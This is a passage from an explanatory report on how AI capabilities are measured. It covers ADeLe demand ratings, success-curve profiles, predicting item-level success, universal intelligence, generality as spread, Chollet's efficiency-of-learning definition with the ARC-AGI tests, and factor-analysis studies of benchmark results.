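A more serious worry is that GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also one of the models tested, so it might rate items as hard because it finds them hard. Zhou and colleagues looked for a correlation between its disagreements with the human raters and its wrong answers. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 demands, though it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. They also replaced GPT-4o with another model, DeepSeek-V3, and the new ratings predicted the tested models' results nearly as well. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model agreed less with the human ratings and gave somewhat worse predictions. So the method probably does not depend on the quirks of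 one rater, although language models could all misjudge what makes an item hard in the same way.

### Reading a profile from success curves

To measure a system's ability in logic, Zhou and colleagues use only items whose other demands are no higher than their logic demand. Otherwise, a system may fail an item that needs logic at level 3 and chemistry at level 5 because of the chemistry. They then fit a logistic curve to the system's success rates at each logic level, much as METR does for tasks of different lengths. The system's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. They measure other abilities the same way.

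For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 items remain, and the curve of success rate against level crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability. Zhou and colleagues use this case to distinguish ability from performance. The model averages 62% on these items. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would bring the average below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same.

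An ability measured this way is calculated from one system's answers alone, so it doesn't depend on which other systems were tested, unlike a factor score or a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It still depends on the items, because demands tend to rise together. The demand for forming new concepts, for example, correlates at more than 0.8 with two other demands. If most items that need level 4 logic also need level 4 mathematical knowledge, they count towards both curves, and a system that fails them for lack of knowledge will also get a low level for logic. Adding items with a different mix of demands could change this, but copying existing items would not.

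Zhou and colleagues reply that a correlation of 0.8 still allows items that are high on one demand and at 0 on the other. Such items show that the two demands are distinct, but a tester needs many of them to measure the two abilities separately, and existing benchmarks contain few. More than a third of the collection comes from MMLU-Pro, according to the item counts in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. Many of MMLU-Pro's questions, which cover academic and professional subjects, require both knowledge and reasoning.

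The curves also have no data points above level 5. When a strong model still passes more than half the items at that level, its curve has to be extended to find where it reaches 50%. To guide the extension, Zhou and colleagues assume that every system scores 0 at an imaginary level 20, and this point carries half the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates well above 5 therefore depend a good deal on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of rubrics, from level 5 to 10+, for the hardest items.

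Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, ranging from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. Levels of knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also did better on social understanding, but that result rests on only about 300 items. In both model families where Zhou and colleagues could compare sizes, the largest model's levels were only slightly higher than the second-largest's.

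### Tasks with similar demands

Demand levels also provide a measure of task similarity that needs no test results. Two items are alike if their levels are close on every demand. With invented average levels for four tasks on four of the demands, the comparison looks like this:

| Task | Quantitative reasoning | Logic | Verbal comprehension | Formal-science knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
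| Algebra | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Translating a text | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Summarising an article | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

One can measure the distance between two tasks by squaring their difference on each demand and adding the squares. Translating and summarising are then 1 apart, while algebra and summarising are 9 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 28 apart. These distances would be the same even if every system scored 100 on all four tasks, when measures based on results fail.

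Adding is almost as close to summarising (a distance of 11) as to algebra (9), because the distance combines differences in kind and in level, as Hernández-Orallo's distance between policies does. Comparing the levels one ability at a time avoids this. Algebra needs at least as much of every ability as adding does, so a system with enough ability for algebra should also manage adding. But adding and summarising each need more of some ability than the other does.

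Zhou and colleagues used distances of this kind to shorten their test. They counted an item as redundant if the ten items with the closest demands were, on average, very close to it, then removed 90% of the redundant items at random. This left 6,179 of the 16,108 items. The 15 models' profiles hardly changed, so the removed items had added little to the measurement of these abilities.

Items with the same demands can need different solutions. Social-science knowledge, for example, covers history, psychology, literature and art. A question about American court procedure and one about medieval painting could both be at level 5 and match on every other demand, but someone who can answer one may not be able to answer the other. Perhaps for this reason, the curves for social-science knowledge are among the flattest, so the demand level is a weak predictor of which items a model passes. Similar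 demands are therefore better evidence that two tasks are alike when the tasks test reasoning than when they test knowledge.

### What benchmarks measure

Once the items have ratings, one can check whether a benchmark measures what its developers intended. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark lacks *sensitivity* if its items cover only a narrow range of levels of the intended ability, and lacks *specificity* if its items also vary widely in other demands. A set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination lacks specificity because it also requires a good deal of most other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time lack sensitivity because nearly all their items are at the same few levels.

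The ADeLe Team gave 14 of the benchmarks a percentage for validity. Each percentage matches the number of abilities that the benchmark's developers claimed it measured and that it did measure, divided by the number that met at least one of those two conditions. The highest was 40%, for a set of university science problems, and nine benchmarks got 0%.

The figure of zero is harsh, because an exam whose questions all needed logic at level 4 would count as not measuring logic, even though nobody could pass it without logic. Such an exam would show whether a system reaches level 4, but it could not distinguish level 1 from level 2. The percentages are therefore best read as a warning that a benchmark's name may not describe the ability behind its scores.

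Demand ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. It also scored close to 100% on GSM8K, the school word problems that Hendrycks and colleagues use. One could use these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it cannot. Zhou and colleagues found that quantitative and logical demands were mostly around level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half, while most other demands rose only slightly. The model's success curve is steepest in that range, so its profile predicts a large drop. A much weaker or much stronger model would show a smaller drop on the same problems.

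### Predicting success on new items

If the demands are well chosen, they should predict which items a system will pass. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor is a *random forest*, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

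They compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is also a random forest, but its inputs are *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a language model with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a specialised processor for each tested model, while training on the demand levels took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the work of rating the items.

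A good predictor has to rank items well, and a common measure of this is *AUROC*. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the system passed than to a randomly chosen item it failed. For example, suppose a predictor gives 90% and 60% to two passed items, and 70% and 20% to two failed ones. The passed item ranks higher in every pair except 60% and 70%, which is three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

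The probabilities should also be right on average, which is called *calibration*. To find the *calibration error*, researchers group items with similar predictions, compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a system passes 70 of 100 items with a prediction of 80%, and 96 of 300 items with a prediction of 30%, the gaps are 10 and 2 percentage points, and the calibration error is (100 × 10 + 300 × 2) / 400 = 4 points. A predictor needs to do well on both measures, because one that gave every item the system's average score would have no calibration error on familiar items but an AUROC of 0.5.

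Zhou and colleagues tested the predictors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table shows the average AUROC over the 15 models, which gives more weight to models with higher scores, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets:

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
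|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks items as well as the demand levels do, but the demand levels rank them better as the items become less familiar. A predictor that works from the text can learn that questions about a certain topic were hard in the training data, but questions about that topic may not be hard in a new benchmark. On unseen benchmarks, predictions from the embeddings were no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the demand levels capture something that carries over from one task to another.

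The advantage is smaller than some summaries suggest. Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That number probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. On unseen benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.83. For o1, the strongest model, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

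Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. If so, stronger systems would be even harder to predict without new items. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. The later version in *Nature* extended the ratings to newer benchmarks but kept the same 15 models. Microsoft's article also mentions GPT-5's gains on reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rubrics in a study of *propensities*, or what AI systems tend to do rather than what they can do. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the preprint and has asked other researchers to help write a new version.

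### Choosing the demands in advance

Factor analysis derives abilities from test results, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose their 18 demands beforehand, drawing on research on people, animals and machines. The ADeLe Team defends this choice by arguing that the factors found in AI systems change with the sample of systems. But a list chosen in advance could divide abilities wrongly or leave some out. ADeLe covers only text, and it has no demand for keeping new information from one session to the next, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would not show up in its ADeLe profile.

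Researchers can partly test the list by checking how well it predicts performance. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same items on two other schemes: Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, and a list of six common uses of language models. On familiar tasks, predictions from each scheme reached an AUROC of only 0.66, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe. These results suggest that the initial choice of abilities matters quite a lot, although the ADeLe Team later wrote that it matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts.

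ADeLe's strongest competitor was a single rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4o. This rating scored 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on unseen benchmarks, where ADeLe scored 0.75. For two of DeepSeek's reasoning models, it did slightly better than ADeLe on unseen benchmarks. Someone who believes in one general capability could reasonably argue that difficulty accounts for most of the predictive power when the items are really new.

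Fewer demands may also be enough. The AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.74 with only unguessability and the five most informative demands. Zhou and colleagues object that the most informative demands differ between model families. Volume, for example, is among the top ten for the OpenAI and Llama models but not for DeepSeek's. Dropping demands because they add little for today's models could make predictions worse for later ones. That is a sensible reason to keep a long list for diagnosis, but the evidence from prediction does not by itself show that 18 is the right number.

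In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published AI capability indicators, a set of scales with its own list of abilities. Experts decide each system's level on these scales without this kind of test. The ADeLe Team calls the indicators perhaps the most notable alternative to its own method. It considers ADeLe more robust because test results can show that a list of abilities predicts badly, but acknowledges that the OECD's approach is simpler and useful to policymakers.

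Experts can also consider abilities for which no good set of items exists. ADeLe could not give a robot a level for handling objects until somebody wrote the rubric and collected the items. But if two experts put a system at different levels, they have no success curve to show which level is right. They also can't turn a level into the chance that the system will pass a particular item.

### When one ability makes up for another

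The example of (1, 2, 4, 2) and (0, 4, 1, 0) assumes that a shortfall in one ability is enough to cause failure, but another ability can often make up for it. Someone who cannot see a friend's face clearly may recognise the voice, and a system that is weak at logic may remember the answer to a similar puzzle. Psychologists call such abilities *compensatory*.

Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that allows different amounts of compensation. For each ability a and demand d, it computes σ(a − d), where σ is the logistic function used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then combines the results with a generalised mean:

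prediction = (average of σ(a − d)^r)^(1/r).

With r = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. At r = 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values. As r falls, the lowest value counts for more, and when r is very negative, the result depends almost entirely on it.

In the example, the differences between ability and demand are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If we ignore guessing, the ordinary average is 67%, the geometric mean is 52%, and the lowest value is 12%. Only the lowest value clearly predicts the failure the example was meant to illustrate. With 18 abilities, the averages dilute a single shortfall even more. If 17 values were 90% and one was 12%, the geometric mean would still be about 80%.

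Zhou and colleagues reported results for r = 0, 0.25 and 1, and r = 0.25 did best, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.74 for the other two. This suggests that abilities partly make up for one another. But the differences are small, and without results for a negative r, we can't tell how well a strict rule based on the weakest ability would have done. The formula's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with errors of 11 to 21 points.

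The random forest can learn, for instance, that a model nearly always fails when logic is at level 5, whatever the other demands are. Zhou and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which adds up the demands with fixed weights, so less of one always offsets more of another. It reached 0.80 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for the random forest. Part of that gap may be due to shortfalls that nothing else can offset, but the random forest can also fit a sudden drop in success as a single demand rises, which logistic regression cannot.

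## The case for measuring breadth and learning without a list of abilities

Any list of abilities, including those in ADeLe and *A Definition of AGI*, can leave out something that matters. One alternative is to add up a system's performance on every task a computer could set, and another is to check how consistently it succeeds as tasks get harder. A more radical alternative is to ignore what a system can already do and measure how efficiently it learns. Each replaces the list with some other choice that can heavily affect the results.

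### Performance in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They make this precise using reinforcement learning, in which each action brings an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased towards heads, an agent that keeps count can learn to guess two.

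Almost any test fits this form, so Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a program can compute, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, and they cannot all have the same weight. Simpler environments therefore count for more:

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's *universal intelligence*. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. Full reward in one 10-bit environment therefore counts as much as full reward in 1,024 20-bit environments.

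The weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests still mark 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards the preference for simple explanations on average, even though a simple guess will sometimes be wrong.

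IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low. It plays chess superbly but can do nothing useful in any other environment, and chess has a tiny weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The basic learner would be hopeless at chess, but it would score higher because it would gain some reward in many simple environments.

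The formula also deals with the grouping problem from the start of the report, since nobody has to decide whether algebra and geometry are one kind of work or two. Suppose someone splits a task into two versions, each of which takes one more bit to describe than the original. Each version then has half the original weight, so together they count as much as the single task did.

The weights still depend on a choice, however, because K varies with the machine that runs the programs. The variation matters little for a long string, but here K is an exponent, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about 1,000. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that two agents could swap ranks under a different machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

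If there is no limit on the choice of machine, that choice can move an agent's score across almost the entire possible range. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which only the first action matters. One action leads to full reward for ever, and another leads to none. With a suitable machine, this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, regardless of how either performs in other environments. The choice of machine can also give a nearly maximal score to an agent that does nothing, and a score close to zero to AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the maximum.

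Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, but they know of no machine that is the natural choice. One could require that the machine and an agreed standard machine be able to imitate each other with short programs, but then the choice of standard matters instead. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. A basic learner would probably still score higher than Deep Blue under most reasonable machines. It is much less clear that two language models of similar strength would rank in the same order under all of them.

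Even with an agreed machine, very simple environments would decide nearly the whole score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, the size of about a dozen letters of ordinary computer text, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the rest almost completely determine Υ. The weights of all environments add up to a finite total, so those of the very complex ones must be negligible. An agent that mastered every environment up to 100 bits and failed at all the others would score almost as well as one that mastered everything.

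Since K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to approximate Υ, which it describes as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

Legg and Hutter also wonder whether a person would score all that highly on the universal scale compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain deals with information from human senses. François Chollet considers this a reason to give up the scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that human intelligence is broad but still specialised, like physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short tour through a few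 points on a map, but when asked for the longest tour, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. If a measure gives equal standing to problems that no person would ever care about, a high score on it may not be worth much. One can still measure breadth, but over a narrower set of tasks.

### Even success up to a level of difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo, who proposed the distance between policies, introduced a measure of generality with several colleagues in 2021. It requires a set of items and a difficulty rating for each one, but no list of abilities. An agent is fully general if it solves every item up to some level of difficulty. That level can be low, so a system that solves only easy items can be more general than a specialist that solves much harder ones.

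Let ψ(h) be the share of items of difficulty h that an agent gets right. Its *capability* is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

An agent that gets everything right up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. The average difficulty of the items it solves is 2.5, exactly half its capability. No agent with a capability of 5 can have a lower average, because this one has already solved all the easiest items. *Spread* measures how far an agent departs from this pattern:

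S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)),

where H is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. *Generality* is 1/S. Here are three invented agents, all with a capability of 5:

| Success rate | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to 5, then 0% | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| 100% up to 4, 50% from 4 to 6, then 0% | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% from 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

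For the agent in the middle row, the area is 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. H is the sum of difficulty times success rate along the curve, divided by the capability. The part up to 4 contributes 8 and the part from 4 to 6 contributes 5, so H is 13/5 = 2.6. The spread is then √(5 × 0.2) = 1. For the agent in the bottom row, H is 5 and the spread is √(5 × 5) = 5.

If a test's items are evenly distributed in difficulty from 0 to 10, all three agents get half of them right, so their average scores are the same. The agent in the bottom row might be a system that can do all the mathematics in the test and none of the language. The measure detects this specialisation without anyone labelling the items as mathematics or language. But a system that understands every subject and makes careless mistakes half the time would have the same curve. A large spread is a sign that something other than difficulty determines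 which items an agent solves, but it doesn't show what that is.

A small spread makes an agent predictable. If two agents both have a spread of 0, the more capable one can do everything the other can. An agent's spread, like its ADeLe level, depends only on its own results. Spread can therefore show which members of a population are general, which a general factor cannot do.

A maze test illustrates the difference. Hernández-Orallo's team gave 496 people 23 mazes, in which they had to find the route that collected the most dots. On the team's rescaled measure of generality, someone who solves everything up to a certain difficulty scores 1, someone who does equally well at every difficulty scores 0, and someone who solves only the hardest items scores −1. The average was 0.31, and about 13% of the people scored below 0, which means they did relatively badly on the easier mazes. No single factor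 explained more than about 12% of the variance, so a factor analyst might have concluded that there was little generality to find, even though some individuals were very general.

The team also compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on a test that involved continuing or completing a series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed easy series of other kinds.

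In a study of memory, ten rats had to tell new odours from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. Most of the rats' success curves were nearly flat. These rats made mistakes with few odours to remember and still did fairly well with many, so the number of odours poorly predicted whether a rat would succeed. This result was less expected, because scientists who use this task often assume that an animal remembers everything up to some limit and then fails, which would give a spread near 0.

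The team also looked for a pattern Spearman suggested, in which *g* matters less among more able people. If the same held for the team's measure, more capable individuals would tend to be less general. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for people on the letter series, so neither test supports the idea. The team found a clear negative correlation in only one of its analyses. Spearman's own hypothesis could still be true, because the team measured the spread of each person's successes rather than the strength of a factor in a group.

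That exception came from 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species, using the size of their petals and sepals. It appeared under one measure of difficulty, which counts a flower as hard if the flowers most similar to it belong to other species. By that measure, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. The team then rescored the same answers, counting a flower as hard if a decision tree needs many questions to classify it. By the second measure, the most capable program was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine, two other standard methods.

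A bigger change is possible when a test mixes different kinds of task. Suppose a test has equal numbers of sums and translations, and a system solves every sum and fails every translation. If difficulty is the time a person needs, and both kinds of item are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the system solves half the items at every level. Its capability is 5 and its spread is 5. A researcher could instead rate difficulty by the length and running time of a program that solves the item, as Levin's Kt does. On this scale, all the sums might fall between 0 and 5 and all the translations between 5 and 10. The system then solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond, so its spread is 0 and this narrow specialist counts as perfectly general, even though its answers are the same.

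Hernández-Orallo's team could accept this outcome, because they think of difficulty as the resources a task requires. A system that can do every task requiring few resources and none requiring many is general in their sense, though hardly in the everyday sense. Researchers could also define difficulty by results, so that the hardest items are the ones most agents fail. They would not have to analyse the tasks, but generality would again depend on the population of agents. If someone added a thousand copies of the system that only does sums to that population, sums would become easy and translations hard.

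### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate language models by their generality instead of trying to measure their intelligence. They say such attempts usually depend on two doubtful assumptions. The first, *stability*, is that a fixed set of tasks can stand for everything worth testing. The second, *realism*, is that intelligence is a real property that explains why a system succeeds. Psychologists and neuroscientists have not agreed on what this property is, and results on different tasks could correlate simply because the tasks overlap.

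They illustrate the argument with engineers who build robots to play sports. One engineer prepares a robot for handball and badminton and may find that it fails at polo. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports, which may not exist. A third tries to do as well as possible across all three sports, without assuming that skill carries over from one sport to another or that athletic intelligence exists. The example shows that one can want a general system without believing in general intelligence, but it doesn't rule out general intelligence. Dhar and colleagues accept that it may exist, but think that mentioning it adds nothing to an evaluation.

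They also make a good case against relying on averages. A system that fails on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest, but behave very differently in use, so evaluators have to look at how success changes with difficulty. However, one of Dhar and colleagues' two definitions of generality is a model's expected performance across a distribution of tasks, which is itself an average. The three agents with a capability of 5 would be equally general by that definition on items spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10.

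Their other definition is 1/S, which they credit to Hernández-Orallo's team, but they calculate S differently:

S² = ∫ (h − H)² ψ(h) dh.

This formula measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their average difficulty, so it penalises an agent for solving a wide range of items. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets a spread of about 3.2 instead of 0. One that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets 9.1, while one that solves only half of those items at each level gets 6.5. If the second of these agents learned to solve the other half, it would be rated less general. The 2021 formula does not have this problem, so the argument for looking at the whole curve still holds.

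The distribution of tasks is harder to fix. Dhar and colleagues say evaluators need a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but not a permanent list. Not having a permanent list makes it easier to add tasks as people find new uses for AI. Somebody still has to decide what the sample should represent, which brings back the problem of weights from the start of the report.

Dhar and colleagues also offer a proof that testing on more tasks makes the estimate of average performance more accurate. The conclusion is sensible, but their bound on the error shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows, even if there is only one task. Testing a system on a million sums would measure very precisely how well it adds, but its skill at translation would still be unknown.

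### Learning efficiently

Capability and spread describe what an agent can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Fast learning raises an agent's universal intelligence score somewhat, because an agent that works out the rules sooner collects more reward. But an agent whose developers built in the rules collects at least as much reward.

Chollet thinks this leaves out what matters most. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and would probably be good at learning other things. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers did the learning. According to Chollet, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. A test of intelligence should therefore measure how much skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and practice, on tasks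 that require it to adapt.

His definition separates the system that learns from the program it produces. For a game, the learning system might be a method for training neural networks, and the program would be a trained network that plays the game. The network then takes the test alone. He attributes skill to the network and intelligence to whatever produced it.

The definition has three main ingredients, all of which involve the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Chollet calls this program the solution. *Priors* are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to train:

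priors = 1 − K(solution | starting system) / K(solution).

Only knowledge relevant to a task counts as a prior for it. A system that comes with an encyclopedia has hardly any priors for a card game that the encyclopedia does not cover.

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Each step contributes the amount by which the latest data shortens the program needed to get from the system to the solution. The total over training is then divided by K(solution). Data that the system has already absorbed adds nothing. But if the system fails to learn something the first time and has to see it again, the information counts twice, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

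*Generalization difficulty* is how much of the solution is still missing after one combines the starting system with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training:

generalization difficulty = K(solution | training program, starting system) / K(solution).

Chollet gives an example in which a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The test then includes −0.1, which is also true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. That program is longer than the training data requires, but it works better on new points. A task has high generalization difficulty when the shortest program that fits the training data is a poor guide to new cases.

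For each task, the system's intelligence is then roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

where *value* is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The full formula averages this over the different ways training could go and over all the tasks in a chosen range, which Chollet calls the *scope*.

Suppose four systems all reach the same skill, and that skill and value are both 1. The solution is 100 bits long. The figures are invented:

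| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly and adapts to an unfamiliar test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Adapts to the same test, but needs to see everything twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Has 90 bits of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trains on material that covers the whole test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all four systems the same score. The system with 90 built-in bits scores low here because its developers built in nearly all of the solution. The system in the bottom row scores 0 because the simplest program that fits its training material also passes the test, so it never has to adapt. Skill that comes from training data therefore doesn't count. A child who learned the whole multiplication table in a day would also score 0 on a test of the table, and would have to multiply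 larger numbers to earn any credit.

This approach suits someone who wants to know how a system will handle unfamiliar work. It is of little use to someone who wants a good translator and doesn't care how it learned to translate. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when a system is meant only for a particular task.

The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it for a real system. Chollet therefore recommends a simpler comparison between systems that start with similar knowledge and aim for the same level of skill at the same tasks. The system that needs less practice counts as more intelligent.

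A test that compares machines with people should assume only what people know from a very early age. Chollet takes four kinds of knowledge from research on child development. Infants seem to expect objects to hold together and persist. They recognise that some things act towards goals, have a sense of small numbers, and understand basic geometry, such as distance and being inside something. The test should therefore avoid language, learned symbols such as arrows, and games like chess that some people have practised.

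This approach avoids a list of abilities, but it still requires a list of assumed knowledge and a choice of scope, as he openly acknowledges. He believes that intelligence exists only relative to some range of tasks, so he chooses the range that people can handle. Someone who cared about a different range could get a different ranking from the same formula.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to follow these guidelines. In each task, the test-taker sees a few example grids with their solutions, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, so memorising the answer to one should not help much with the next.

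The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces these puzzles with small interactive environments, like video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people. This is closer to the definition of intelligence as efficient learning, because the number of actions roughly measures experience within the test.

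People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test came out. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

On the same day, the foundation also recorded a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score is from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare all developers' models. The higher score is from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context window during a game.

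Either score could be the better measure of Astra's ability to learn. A player who cannot keep track of earlier moves will repeat mistakes, and managing memory is a normal part of learning. If OpenAI's features would help equally with any long task, it is reasonable to treat them as part of the system and accept the 99.9%. If the designers had tests like this one in mind, they may have supplied some of the skill behind the extra 37 points, and Chollet's formula would count that skill under priors. We cannot tell which is true from the two scores alone. The disagreement is similar to the one over whether a memory test should allow external tools.

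The scores also leave out what a model learned before the test. They count the actions a model takes inside an environment, but a developer could train it on thousands of similar games beforehand. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months could therefore reflect more efficient learning, more relevant training, or both. New environments help because a model cannot have memorised them, but they can still resemble ones it has trained on.

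It is also unclear whether ARC scores predict performance on other tasks. Chollet himself says that a good test of intelligence should correlate with success on real-world tasks. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The patterns were quite different, and a model with a higher ARC score was not necessarily more popular. Models with high ARC scores also did not reliably score high on science questions, programming or picking out names and other details from a text.

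This is a problem for anyone who uses ARC scores to choose an assistant, but it is weaker evidence against ARC as a test of learning. Votes depend partly on style, and a model can do well on familiar kinds of question because its training covered them. ARC is designed to exclude that kind of skill. A fairer check would be to give models work that is new to all of them and see whether those with higher ARC scores need less practice to do it well.

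## Whether the data show one factor or several

A single number, such as an ARC score or a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, describes a system well only if systems differ mainly in one general capability. Correlations between benchmarks should help show whether they do, but researchers who have analysed them disagree about the number of factors. Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in 591 models, as did Haznitrama and colleagues in 156. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) found three factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025) found eight, and Huang and Gu (*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, 2026) used three for a much larger sample. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) preferred one general factor and six narrower ones. Krakauer (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026) found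 a single component that seemed to weaken over time.

| Study | Systems | Tests | Method | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis with correlated factors | 3 | 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Bifactor model | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% by the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis with uncorrelated factors | 8 | 85% was the target |
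| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal component analysis | 1 | 90% |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | Items from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six factor models | 1 general, 6 narrower | – |
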